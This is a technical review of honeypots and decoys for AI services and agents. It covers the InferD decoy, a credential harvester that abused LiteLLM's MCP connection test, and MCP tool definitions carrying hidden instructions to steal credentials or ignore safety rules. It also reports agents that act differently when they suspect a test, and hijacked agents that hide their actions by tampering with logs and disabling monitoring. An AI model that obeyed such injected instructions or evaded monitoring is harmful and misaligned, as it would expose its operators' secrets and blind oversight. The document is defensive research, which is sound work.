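InferD imitates 14 services using only prepared answers. Nine are programs that companies run themselves and that attackers find by scanning, including Ollama and the gateway LiteLLM. The other five are hosted services that customers normally reach with a key, such as the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

When a request arrives, InferD records its content and the sender's address. It then picks a prepared answer, fills in details such as the request number, and logs what the request would have done on a real server. For example, if a visitor tells the fake Ollama server to download a model, InferD replies in the right format and logs the model's name but downloads nothing. It handles tool calls the same way, storing the arguments without running the tool.

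With the standard network settings for containers, a decoy logs every request as coming from the container's own gateway instead of the visitor's address. No error message appears, so the log looks complete. Hammouchi and Lenzini avoid this by connecting InferD directly to the host's network.

The operating system's kernel adds a second layer of protection. All the imitation services run under one user account, and the kernel blocks any new connection from that account to another machine. Replies can still leave because they use connections that visitors opened. If a bug made InferD follow a link in an attacker's request, the connection would fail. This rule doesn't make the decoy less convincing, because InferD never needs to open outside connections. A high-interaction decoy runs software that may need them, so the defender must allow some outbound traffic or risk the decoy looking broken.

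InferD also hands out fake credentials and checks every key it receives against the ones it planted. When a visitor uses a planted key, some of InferD's answers include a unique marker. If the marker appears in a later request, a model has probably read the answer and repeated part of it.

To find unfamiliar attacks, InferD scans the structure of each request for embedded code, characters with a special meaning in a command shell, web addresses in unexpected fields, and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. A program in a field meant for a model's name is suspicious even if no one has seen that program before. On a real gateway, such a scan would raise many false alarms because developers constantly send code to language models. A decoy has no legitimate users, so a false alarm wastes only a researcher's time.

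### Eight weeks of visits

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Many of the visitors were known scanning services, and 71% of the addresses sent a single request. The other 680 or so sent about 93% of the requests. Most visitors wanted to know what the server was, and 64% of all requests were for the list of models or the front page.

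Some visitors to the fake Ollama server requested models by name, mostly from the Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen families. These models were small enough to run on consumer graphics cards, which suggests the visitors wanted cheap computing power. But Ollama is mainly used for small models, so a decoy that imitates it will attract people who expect small models.

### A harvester that matched no known vulnerability

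The main finding comes from 601 requests that three addresses sent to the imitation of LiteLLM. LiteLLM has a feature for testing the connection to an MCP tool. For one type of tool, the test starts whatever program the request specifies, so anyone who can reach the feature can run a program on the server. Each request contained an encoded program. InferD returned a prepared reply without running any of the programs.

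Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded the program and found a credential harvester. It was designed to search the server for keys to AI and cloud services, use the server's own cloud identity to obtain more, and send the results to the attacker. A second version arrived three days after the first, from a different network, and covered more cloud platforms, so somebody was still developing the tool. All three sources used the same unusual name for their client software, which suggests that they shared a tool but not necessarily an operator.

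InferD's structural scan flagged all 601 requests as they arrived. The scan had no signature for the harvester, and the attack matched no single known vulnerability, so it was novel by the definition used here.

However, the result is narrower evidence of novelty detection than the number of requests suggests. The 601 requests carried two versions of one program, so they are closer to two detections than to 601. The harvester was new, but its requests contained encoded content and commands in request fields, both of which the scan was built to detect. InferD's imitation of LiteLLM also included the connection test as a feature that attackers might abuse.

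To check for missed attacks, Hammouchi and Lenzini tried to decode every stored request, flagged or not. They found three harmless images but no other hidden programs. The check covered only common encodings. It also couldn't cover code sent to the imitation of Jupyter, a tool for running code in a browser, because InferD had flagged those requests without storing the code.

A prompt injection in plain English could evade both methods because it needs neither code nor encoding. The cloud security company Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and other AI services for 90 days, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists prompt injection against agent frameworks as one of three main attack patterns. To find such attacks, a defender has to read the text itself or run an agent on it. InferD's append-only log at least preserves most requests for a later search.

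### How stolen data can leave in a reply

Malicious programs often send stolen data to a server the attacker controls, and egress control can catch them when they open the connection. For example, a company might allow its gateway to contact only three model suppliers and its own cloud services. If a program on the gateway then tries to upload keys to an unknown server, the firewall blocks the upload and raises an alert.

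The harvester does not need that connection, because the attacker already opened one by sending the request, and the gateway is expected to reply. The harvester puts the stolen keys in the description of an invented tool, which the gateway returns in an ordinary list of MCP tools. A monitor of outbound connections records only a request from outside and its reply. The harvester also contacts cloud services to collect more keys, but a gateway may have legitimate reasons to contact them too.

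InferD's kernel rule lets replies out, so it would not have stopped this one. InferD was safe because it never ran the program and held nothing worth stealing. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that operators of real gateways need to inspect the content of replies. Searching replies for known keys would help, but it would miss keys the program had encoded.

Adding a fake cloud key to the gateway would help, because the harvester would probably collect it along with the real ones, but its use would raise an alert only after the theft. The unfamiliar program starting on the gateway might be an earlier sign, since a gateway that mainly forwards requests should start few new processes.

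### Why nobody used InferD's credentials

During the eight weeks, nobody used one of InferD's planted credentials, no marker came back, and no visitor carried out a series of tool calls. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this to their deployment, since the fake credentials were not yet in circulation for thieves to find. The harvester would have looked for credentials, but InferD never ran it. The most capable visitors may also have recognised the prepared answers and left.

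Planted credentials worked better in other decoys that summer. The MCP decoy had three credentials stolen, and a group of decoys described on ai.rud.is (2026) offered visitors settings files with fake AWS keys. On 29 August, one of these decoys gave 17 sets of keys to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, someone tried them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, and requested its cheapest generative model. Other machines repeated the same steps over the following days.

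A decoy can return a settings file as a prepared response, so it doesn't need a real model to follow a theft this far. But the fake keys must be where attackers' programs look for them. InferD's null result is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers steal and use credentials from AI services.

### Intruders who want to use or poison an agent

The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a platform that connects language models to a company's databases, credentials and tools. In *A honeypot's tale* (October 2026), Sekoia researcher Jérémy Scion describes how one intruder stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to turn its agent into an assistant for further attacks, giving it real reconnaissance material to analyse.

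This case involves one intruder on one decoy, so it doesn't show how common such misuse is, but it does show a purpose that counts of scans and exploits can't reveal. It also makes the choice between prepared and generated answers harder. A prepared answer would probably have ended the exchange quickly, since the intruder wanted an analysis of specific material. A capable model might have kept the intruder talking, but it would have helped to attack somebody else. A defender could allow a few exchanges with strict limits on spending and content, then end the session once the purpose is clear.

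In August 2026 an intruder tried to place false tool definitions on a MadPot decoy imitating an MCP server, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). The definitions contained hidden instructions for any agent that connected to send credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore its safety rules. AWS thinks the intruder was only testing the method. The intruder never registered the definitions on the server, no agent loaded them, and the sample ransomware came with a key for recovering the data.

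A company that runs agents can use a capture like this to prepare before its real agents encounter a finished version. It can give the definitions to an expendable agent in a decoy environment and see whether the instructions work on the models it uses.

### Visitors that are AI agents

Some intruders are AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) tried to count them for the research organisation Palisade. They set up vulnerable servers that accepted remote logins at ten addresses, and placed instructions in the text shown to visitors. A language model may follow such instructions, which an ordinary attack program cannot understand. Because a person could follow them too, the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type.

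In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. One visitor that followed the instructions often paused for more than ten seconds, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. Agents that ignored the instructions may have gone uncounted because they would look like ordinary programs.

The count dates from January 2025 and is a poor guide to the present. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers began using the tool within weeks of its release. The security company CrowdStrike linked one group's use of it to attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

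AWS has "moderate confidence" that one visitor to its decoys was an autonomous agent. The visitor asked an imitation MCP server for its list of tools. Within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions, it correctly called the one that gave out fake cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. AWS argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could not have called them.

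The argument about scripts is not conclusive for the first step, because a script could look for any tool whose description mentions credentials. The visitor's later behavior is better evidence. It tried five ways of copying out the fake data and changed its approach when they failed. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

### Controlled tests with attacking agents

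Live decoys can't show what would have happened without them. *Optional Traps* provides that comparison through an experiment that used a fake key in place of a leaked one. The researcher ran 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The service leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
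| The researcher removes the leak | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The researcher replaces the real key with a fake one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The sessions form 20 sets of three, each with the same task and random seed. In all 20 sets, the agent stole the records when the real key was available and failed when the key was fake. If the defence had no effect, each difference between paired sessions would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all 20 would go the same way is then

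2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000019.

The defence therefore almost certainly worked in this laboratory. In the one session that had the fake key but no block, the agent read the page containing the key but sent a different credential, which the service rejected.

Removing the leak had already cut thefts to zero, so this experiment couldn't show whether a decoy can prevent theft. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the researcher gave the attacking client a valid key and had it log in to a decoy service. The system refused the client's next request for the records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The alert therefore stopped a client with a working key, though that client ran a fixed sequence of commands and was not a language model.

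Tracebit's 152 runs used stronger models and a larger environment, with ten possible attack paths. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without a decoy and in none with one, according to Help Net Security. Tracebit did not test a decoy without the text meant to trigger safety training, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the decoy alone. The researchers also had not tested models whose safety training had been removed.

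The agents in Tracebit's test set off the decoys in every case, unlike the agent in the first experiment of *Optional Traps*, perhaps because Tracebit had told them to explore the account. Tracebit sells such decoys, so another team should repeat the test.

An agent that connects to a decoy service may also belong to someone who isn't attacking anyone. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which somebody found a decoy model server and offered it to others as a free source of model answers. A genuine coding agent then connected and sent the decoy its session history, the output of file commands and a list of its tools, so an operator who had meant to record attackers received a stranger's private work. A decoy with a working model would probably attract more of these users, because its answers would be useful.

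## Making a decoy hard to tell from a real deployment

An attacker who recognises a decoy can leave, or can carry on with methods that defenders already know. In *SoK*, a survey of research on honeypots and language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that new attack techniques presumably cost more than old ones, so attackers have a reason to check for decoys and try cheaper methods before using a new technique. If so, a decoy that is easy to recognise will mostly record known attacks. To see novel attacks, a defender needs a decoy that can withstand some checking, and a way to measure how much it can withstand.

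### A guessing test

Suppose an observer sees either the real deployment or the decoy, each with probability 1/2, and has to guess which it is. The two are indistinguishable to that observer if no strategy does better than random guessing, which is right half the time.

An observation is anything the observer can see, such as a reply and the time it took. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the real deployment produces observation *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the decoy does. The best strategy is to name whichever deployment produces the observation more often, and its accuracy is

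1/2 + TV/2.

TV is the total variation distance between what the two deployments let the observer see:

TV = 1/2 × Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

TV is half the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 when both deployments produce every observation equally often, and 1 when they have no observation in common. The best strategy's accuracy is half the sum, over all observations, of the larger of *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their absolute difference. Over all observations, the averages add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to TV, so the accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

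Suppose a real mail service takes more than three seconds to answer 10% of requests, and its decoy takes that long for 60%. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.5, so an observer can reach at most 75% accuracy after one request. An observer who guesses "decoy" after a slow answer and "real" otherwise correctly identifies 60% of decoys and 90% of real services.

Repeated requests raise an observer's best accuracy because small differences accumulate. Suppose a decoy answers 1 request in 20 with something impossible, such as an invoice dated next year, and the real service never does. After one request, TV is 0.05 and the best accuracy is 52.5%. After *n* independent requests, TV is the chance of at least one impossible answer, 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The best accuracy is about 82% after twenty requests and about 98% after sixty. More requests can never lower it, since the observer can ignore the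 extra answers. A decoy that works against an observer who sends five requests may be useless against one who sends a hundred, or against several who share their results.

A defender who runs this test needs many guesses. With 100 guesses, an observer who can't tell a decoy from a real deployment will score between about 40% and 60% in most tests. Distinguishing 52.5% accuracy from chance takes about 1,500 guesses. The result also applies only to the observers who took part, and others may be better at spotting the decoy.

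A defender also has to test a decoy separately for each kind of observer, because a decoy that the attacker can't tell from a real deployment can still be obvious to the agent inside it. An attacker who emails the agent sees only its responses, such as a reply, a visit to a link or an attempted payment. A website's operator can record the agent's connection, browser and timing. The agent sees the most, including the files, the tool results and its own instructions.

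### Criteria from decoy documents and passwords

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009) addressed this problem for documents. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues planted fake tax forms, receipts and logins to catch insiders who steal files. In their test of believability, the thief receives one real document and one decoy and tries to pick the real one. If the thief succeeds only half the time, the decoy is perfect. Bowen and colleagues concede that perfect decoys may be unattainable, especially when a program generates them, but keep the definition as a goal.

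The test allows only evidence inside the two documents, but Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that some thieves have more. One might look up the name on a fake login in a public directory. The most dangerous thief knows that the company uses decoys and has tools for finding them. Ideally, this knowledge would be no more useful than knowing an encryption method without the key, but how to achieve that was an open problem. An attacking agent with a search tool can check a name in seconds, so decoys for agents should at least hold up when checked against outside sources.

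A decoy should also be enticing enough that an attacker is as likely to choose it as the real documents they want. It should be conspicuous, which Bowen and colleagues measure by how many actions it takes to see it (a file on the desktop takes none). Contact with it should reliably raise an alert. Decoys should vary, so that finding one doesn't reveal the rest. They should not interfere with ordinary work, and legitimate users should be able to recognise them easily.

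An agent sees a decoy tool without searching for it, because the harness puts every tool's description in the model's prompt. Finding a fake key three folders down takes several tool calls. The decoy tool is therefore more likely to catch a hijacked agent, but also more likely to distract an honest one. In an invented example, 100 of a million runs contain a successful attack. A prominent, tempting decoy attracts 60% of the hijacked agents and 0.5% of the honest ones, which gives 60 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones. A better hidden decoy attracts 20% and 0.001%, which gives 20 real alerts and about 10 false ones. A defender therefore has to consider how often a decoy attracts honest agents as well as how often it attracts hijacked ones.

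A company can reduce the conflict for human staff by telling them which files are decoys. Researchers also proposed translating most of a decoy into a language nobody at the company uses, leaving tempting details such as company names in English. Employees would see at once that the file was not theirs, and a thief might have to copy it out of the company to translate it. Neither method suits agents, because language models can read most languages, and an agent that has been told which files are decoys still has that information after an attacker hijacks it.

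Bowen and colleagues thought that believability might matter less than enticement, since an attacker has to open a document to judge it, and opening it can raise the alert. This argument is weaker for agents, which open many files during legitimate work. If the alert comes only when someone uses the fake login, the decoy must remain believable after the agent or the attacker has read it.

Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest examined a similar conflict in 2013 with honeywords, which are false passwords stored beside a user's real one. A separate server records which password is real. If a thief cracks the password file and finds 20 passwords for an account that all look equally likely to be real, the thief has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the right one, and a login with any of the other 19 raises an alert. If the real password is a dog's name with a year and the others are random strings, the thief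 will probably choose correctly. But honeywords that resemble the real password too closely cause false alarms when the user mistypes.

An agent can mistake a fake key for the real one when two configuration files contain similar keys. The fake key should look as plausible as the real one to a stranger, but nothing in the agent's task should point to it. A complete decoy environment largely avoids the conflict between these two requirements, because no real user depends on the agent in it.

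### Consistent identities and believable replies

Bridges and colleagues describe four ways attackers recognise honeypots: by their contents, their behaviour, their functional limits, or a combination of these. Their survey covers imitation servers, so any principle taken from it for agent decoys is an inference.

A decoy's contents can reveal it when they don't fit the system it imitates. A small device may appear to run several unrelated databases, or a server may have the same user accounts and folders as every other copy of a honeypot program. One team in the survey used 20 signatures for such default responses to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Another found that changing the welcome messages, files and network services of Cowrie, a popular honeypot, made it harder to detect. Obvious default names for decoy tools can reveal a decoy in the same way.

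An agent decoy needs consistent identities and history. The same people should appear in the mailbox, the calendar and the payment records, and their jobs should fit what they write about. New emails should keep arriving, because a mailbox whose last message is three months old doesn't look like it belongs to a working company. A language model can write all this cheaply, but if it writes each email separately, the emails may contradict each other, for example by giving the finance director two different surnames. The defender can avoid this by first drawing up a fixed list of people, suppliers, projects and dates, then having the model write everything from it.

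An experiment by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that many details of a decoy have to fit its cover story. Its researchers ran the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no outside network access and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, learned a good deal about part of the cloud infrastructure, and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. If a decoy posed as the invoice agent of a trading company, similar traces of a security team would contradict its cover story. No one has tested whether hijacked agents look for such traces, or whether removing them helps to catch attacks.

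Wrong answers or unnatural timing can reveal a decoy. In one study described by Bridges and colleagues, five computer science students judged more than 1,400 replies that GPT-3.5 had written while imitating a command shell. They found only 52% convincing, and the model had particular trouble with long or compound commands. GPT-3.5 is now old, but delay is still a problem because a language model needs time to write a reply that a real server can send almost instantly. Another honeypot that used a language model sometimes replied too slowly and sometimes too quickly.

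A simulated agent is more likely to respond too quickly than too slowly. Real agents can take minutes over a task, so an attacker who receives a complete answer in half a second has reason to be suspicious. Delays should be longer for longer tasks and vary as they do in production. The decoy should also follow a realistic workflow. A production agent may have a queue of other emails, search before it reads, and sometimes repeat a failed step. A defender could reproduce most of this behavior by running the production harness on ordinary office tasks instead of simulating an agent's output. This approach is untested against real attackers.

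Prepared answers, such as those InferD uses, have a different weakness. Suppose that a decoy picks at random from 50 equally likely answers to open-ended questions. Each answer could be perfectly plausible, so one request might reveal nothing. The chance that at least two of *n* answers are the same is

1 − (50/50) × (49/50) × … × ((50 − *n* + 1)/50).

| Requests | Chance of a repeated answer |
|---|---|
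| 5 | about 19% |
| 8 | about 45% |
| 9 | about 53% |
| 15 | about 90% |
| 20 | about 99% |

The chance of a repeated answer passes one half at the ninth request. If a real service never gave the same answer to two different questions, a repeat would identify the decoy with certainty. The guessing formula would then give a best accuracy, based on repeats, of about 77% after nine requests. Writing more answers helps little, because the number of pairs that could match grows roughly with the square of the number of requests. The defender would need about 7,200 answers to keep the chance of a repeat at one half over 100 requests.

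A simpler remedy is to shuffle the 50 answers for each visitor and use every one before repeating any. Each visitor then sees no repeats until the 51st request, although two visitors who compare their answers may still notice duplicates. Shuffling also doesn't fix answers that don't fit the question.

### Tool effects that last and connections that work

A language model can write that a download succeeded, but that message doesn't create a file, send traffic or start a program. Bridges and colleagues call this a functional limit. Simpler failures also end visits early. In a three-week test on the internet, attackers who did more than scan sent an average of 2.96 commands to Cowrie and 5.83 to the best version that used a language model. The longer sessions are consistent with attackers staying while their commands appear to work, but they don't show that anyone believed the decoy was real.

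In an agent decoy, the effects of tool calls should persist. An email the agent sends should appear in the sent folder and in later searches, a deleted file should be gone, and a payment should reduce the account balance. A model that generates each tool result from scratch may leave out the payment two steps later. The defender can run real mail and file software with invented accounts, or have every imitation tool read and write one shared database. Real software takes more work to isolate, but it produces error messages and odd limits that an imitation would probably lack.

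Network access is harder to imitate because safety and realism conflict. According to the survey, a firewall can reveal a honeypot by blocking connections that a real system would allow. If the decoy fakes a successful upload, whoever runs the receiving server can notice that nothing arrived. Allowing all connections would remove both clues but make the decoy unsafe.

Strict egress control in production reduces this problem. If the company's real agents can reach only 12 approved services, a decoy has to imitate only those 12, and a refused connection to any other server is normal. Where production agents browse freely, the defender could permit slow, limited browsing but hold back uploads and outgoing mail. An attacker may notice that the data never arrived, but by then the decoy has recorded the attempt. The need for persistent tool effects and plausible network reach is inferred from server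 honeypots. Signs of virtualisation, which could reveal a phone honeypot to malware, are less of a problem for agent decoys.

Attackers can also combine weak clues. If five independent clues, such as the delay and the age of the newest email, each point to the right answer 60% of the time, an observer who follows the majority is right about 68% of the time. Programs that learn from many features at once have identified simple honeypots with high accuracy, and Bridges and colleagues report that language models can find such weaknesses automatically.

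A defender can't list in advance every clue that might expose a decoy, so the safest starting point is probably a copy of the production deployment with the same model, prompts and tools. The defender then replaces the data, the credentials, the services behind the tools, and any confidential details in the prompts, which an intruder may be able to read. The defender has to justify any other difference. This principle is also untested, and it conflicts with using an especially susceptible model to find injections. A susceptible model is still suitable for testing saved documents, whose authors can't observe the test and respond to it.

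### How often hacking agents recognised decoys

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested decoys of 16 small web applications, including a forum, a login service and a shopping cart. No real application ran behind a decoy. Instead, a language model answered every request using the application's technical description. Four hacking agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each tried to reach a goal such as deleting a database table. Their instructions allowed them to report a honeypot and leave. The same agents also attacked real versions of the applications, which showed how often they suspected a honeypot where there was none.

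The four agents recognised 24% of the decoys in which one of five models wrote the replies, and recognised simple decoys that followed fixed rules far more often. They sent an average of 78.5 requests per session to the model-powered decoys and 30.7 to the simple ones.

Accuracy in the guessing test depends on how often an agent mistakes a real application for a decoy, as well as how often it recognizes a decoy. In one comparison, Gemini CLI reported a honeypot in 33% of sessions with a decoy and 26% of sessions with a real application. If both kinds of session were equally common, its verdicts would be right about 53.5% of the time, the average of 33% for decoys and 74% for real applications. When the agent knew only the names of the application's functions, the rates were 45% and 32%, for an accuracy of about 56.5%. Both accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the agents'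 main goal was to break into the application, so an observer who concentrated on telling decoys from real applications might do better.

Vero and colleagues then tried several designs against Gemini CLI. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the replies in the first four rows of the table. The last two rows are versions of Trapster, an existing honeypot framework.

| Decoy design | Recognised by the agent | Functional tests passed | Response time |
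|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees the whole session | 38% | 97% | 2.5 seconds |
| Fixed templates for some replies | 41% | 96% | 4.4 seconds |
| Reuses stored replies from other sessions | 59% | 81% | 2.5 seconds |
| Leaves out the history when a second model judges it unnecessary | 66% | 61% | 8.8 seconds |
| Trapster with a language model | 99% | 11% | 0.5 seconds |
| Trapster with fixed patterns | 97% | 6% | under 0.01 seconds |

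Reusing stored replies made the decoy more recognisable without changing the response time, probably because a reply from another session can contradict what has happened in this one. The agents often cited inconsistencies with the application's description or with earlier requests as their reason for suspicion. This is the best evidence for making tool effects persist, although it comes from web applications rather than agent tools. The difference between 38% and 41% is too small to mean much, since each row is based on about 80 sessions.

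The agents also cited slow replies and timeouts, but faster replies did not always make a decoy harder to recognise. With DiffusionGemma, a model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, replies took 0.6 seconds and the agent recognised 50% of the decoys. Stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, but recognition rose to 79%. Both Trapster versions were fast but failed almost every functional test. The version with a language model gives the model only the address of each request, so the reply can't reflect anything else the visitor sent. Vero and colleagues expected Trapster to do badly because its makers didn't design it to imitate a particular application in detail.

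Giving a decoy a task besides imitation made it easier to recognise. When the researchers told the model to slip prompt injections into its replies if it thought the visitor was an AI agent, average recognition rose from 24% to 50% and sessions became shorter. Some models put injections even into replies to harmless requests. Telling the model to persuade visitors that the application was secure lengthened sessions to 101.9 requests but raised recognition to 45%. A defender who mainly wants to observe a new attack is probably better off with a decoy that only imitates the original.

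These results may overstate how well decoys of larger systems would work. The applications were small, the model had a complete description of each, and no human experts took part. *Say Shibboleth* also reports that attacking agents can identify common honeypots when their instructions prepare them to look for one.

### Websites that show agents different content

If a website's operator can recognise agents, the site can send them an injection and send everyone else an ordinary page. An analyst who opens the address after an alert would then find nothing wrong. The operator might also recognise a defender's test agent and send it the ordinary page.

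Related research makes such selective pages plausible. *Say Shibboleth* cites one study that identified which of 14 models controlled a browsing agent from the actions and timings a website had recorded. Other studies it cites distinguished agent programs by traces in their network connections and browsers. The paper's own system, tested on decoy services, named the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time and the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. The system is meant to help defenders identify attacking agents, but a hostile website could exploit the same differences. These results don't show how often websites do so.

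A decoy agent needs to behave like the company's own agents, rather than like a person as a phone honeypot did. It should run in the same harness and browser, during the same hours, and over the same type of network connection. A test agent that connects from a security company's known addresses could be identified by that alone if a site's operator checks them. Making the agent look human could backfire, because the operator might then withhold the injection meant for agents.

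The defender should also save the exact page the agent received and request the same address with an ordinary browser. A hidden instruction in only one version is strong evidence that the site selects content by visitor. Other differences prove little, because many sites change their advertisements and layout between visits. These measures follow from how websites work, but there is little evidence on how well they would expose selective injections.

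### When the agent suspects a test

If an agent suspects that it is in a test, its behavior can distort the results even if the attacker notices nothing. It may refuse an injection that it would follow in a real deployment, and the defender would wrongly conclude that the document containing the injection is harmless. It may also take more risks because it believes that nothing is at stake. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The four recent models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 43 to 67% of scenarios, according to Clubic.

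To judge whether a model can tell decoys from real work, a defender needs to know how often that model voices suspicion in each, on similar tasks. If it voiced suspicion in 60% of decoy runs and 50% of real ones, a guess based on those remarks would be right only 55% of the time. If it voiced suspicion in 60% of decoy runs and almost no real ones, the guess would be right nearly 80% of the time.

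More realistic surroundings seem to reduce suspicion. AISI used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing models, to build a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often in this environment than in Petri itself. AISI also investigated whether models could tell records from the environment apart from records of its own staff's real use of Claude Code. A company could remove personal data from records of its decoy and its real agents, then ask its production model to tell them apart. The model's stated reasons would show the company what to fix, though reading a finished record is different from working inside the decoy.

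If an agent ignores an injection after remarking that the mailbox looks artificial, the run provides little evidence of what the agent would do in production. The defender can correct the detail that prompted the remark and repeat the run. An agent may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so a run without such remarks is only weak evidence that the decoy convinced it.

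## Monitoring that a hijacked agent cannot alter

A decoy can attract an attack and still leave the defender without a reliable record of it. In the invented invoice case, the agent reported that all invoices were paid and didn't mention the transfer to the attacker. The attacker's text had redirected the same model that wrote the report, and an attacker can also use such text to instruct the model to leave things out.

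The harness's log is a better record, but the agent can often reach it too, because many harnesses write it on the machine where the agent runs its shell commands. An agent with enough rights on that machine can change the log or stop the program that writes it, and so can whoever directs the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) reports that audits of recent incidents found that some agents had hidden their actions by disabling monitoring and tampering with logs.

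### Five places to put a monitor

The table lists five positions for a monitor, starting with the one nearest the agent. The framework is the software that developers build the harness on.

| Position | What it records | What it misses | What the defender must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent framework | The task, the prompts, the model's answers and the tool calls | What programs do once a tool call has started them | The framework and every program that can change its files |
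| At a tool proxy, a separate program that passes calls to the tools | Each call and reply that goes through it | Actions that take another route | The proxy, and the absence of other routes |
| In the kernel of the agent's machine | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The reason for any of these | The kernel and everyone with administrator rights |
| Outside the virtual machine | Memory, disk and device activity | Names and purposes, unless the monitor reconstructs them | The host and its hypervisor |
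| On another machine | Whatever arrives there, such as emails, logins and copies of logs | Everything that stays on the agent's machine | The other machine and the connection to it |

A monitor farther from the agent is generally harder to alter, but its records are harder to interpret. A defender can combine monitors at different distances. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each agent job in its own small virtual machine without a network card, and outbound connections, credentials, model requests and changed files can pass only through a proxy on the host. A separate signer, which the agent can't reach, decides what may pass and signs a record of it. If the system can't store a required record, it stops the virtual machine.

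This record covers only what crosses the boundary. A program that the agent starts inside the virtual machine leaves no entry unless, for example, it opens a connection or changes a file that later leaves the machine. The record contains the destination but not the content of encrypted connections that carry none of the managed credentials.

A decoy environment makes it easy to record activity at the point farthest from the agent, because the defender already runs the imitation mail server and payment service and can put them on another machine. If a hijacked agent forwards 20 invoices, the mail server keeps all 20 messages, whatever the agent later does to its own files. The messages don't show which commands the agent ran before sending them, so the defender still needs a monitor closer to the agent.

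### The gap between meaning and effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a program. The agent runs a script from the program's documentation, and the script also sends a file of passwords to a stranger. The framework's log records the task and a successful call to run the script, but not what the script did. The kernel's log records that a shell started, a file was opened and a connection was made to an address, all of which could also happen in a legitimate backup. The defender has to connect the two logs to recognise the attack.

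*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to connect an agent's prompts with its system calls. eBPF runs small programs inside the Linux kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will use only the memory it is allowed to use.

One of AgentSight's eBPF programs watches the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic, and copies each request to the model before encryption and each answer after decryption. This works without support from the agent's framework. Another eBPF program records when the agent, or any program descended from it, starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. AgentSight uses three kinds of evidence to link an action to a model's answer: the process descends from the agent, the action follows the answer within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the action uses a file name, address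 or command from the answer. A second language model reads the combined record and assesses whether the actions fit the task.

The researchers tested AgentSight on one attack. A coding agent had to download and build a project whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score. This shows that the method can work, but its detection rate remains very uncertain. By the Wilson interval used earlier, one success in one attempt is compatible with missing up to 79% of similar attacks. The paper gives no false alarm rate. Longer jobs would also give the second model far more to read, since a team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events even after merging.

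Zheng, Yu and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without it. With AgentSight, the tasks took 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% longer, or 2.9% on average.

The paper calls the boundaries that AgentSight watches "tamper-proof", which is true only if the kernel remains intact. The defender also has to trust that the agent encrypts its traffic with a library AgentSight is watching. Finally, the defender has to trust the second model, even though the record it reads includes the attacker's text. That text could influence the model's verdict, although the model may be less exposed than the agent if it has no tools.

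### Following an attack through files

AgentSight's evidence is weaker when an attack pauses. For example, an agent might write a file that an unrelated program opens the next day, after the half-second window has closed. Two systems from 2026 address this by marking the file itself.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, give every process and file a marker *m* that is either 0 or 1, and the agent starts with 1. When information passes from *u* to *v*, Agent-Warden updates the marker of *v*:

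new *m*(*v*) = *m*(*u*) OR *m*(*v*).

The new marker is 1 if either of the old markers was 1. This rule applies when a process starts another process, writes to a file or reads from one. When a child process ends, its parent also receives the child's marker, even if the parent never used the child's output. Renaming a file doesn't remove its marker.

In every run, the agent started a script, the script wrote a file and had it renamed, and an independent program on the same machine later read it. Both versions of Agent-Warden, which store the markers differently, reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two types of processor. Langfuse, which logs events inside the framework, could not follow the chain after the file passed to the independent program. Because every run used the same sequence, the results show that the markers behave consistently on that sequence but do not show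 whether they can detect a variety of attacks.

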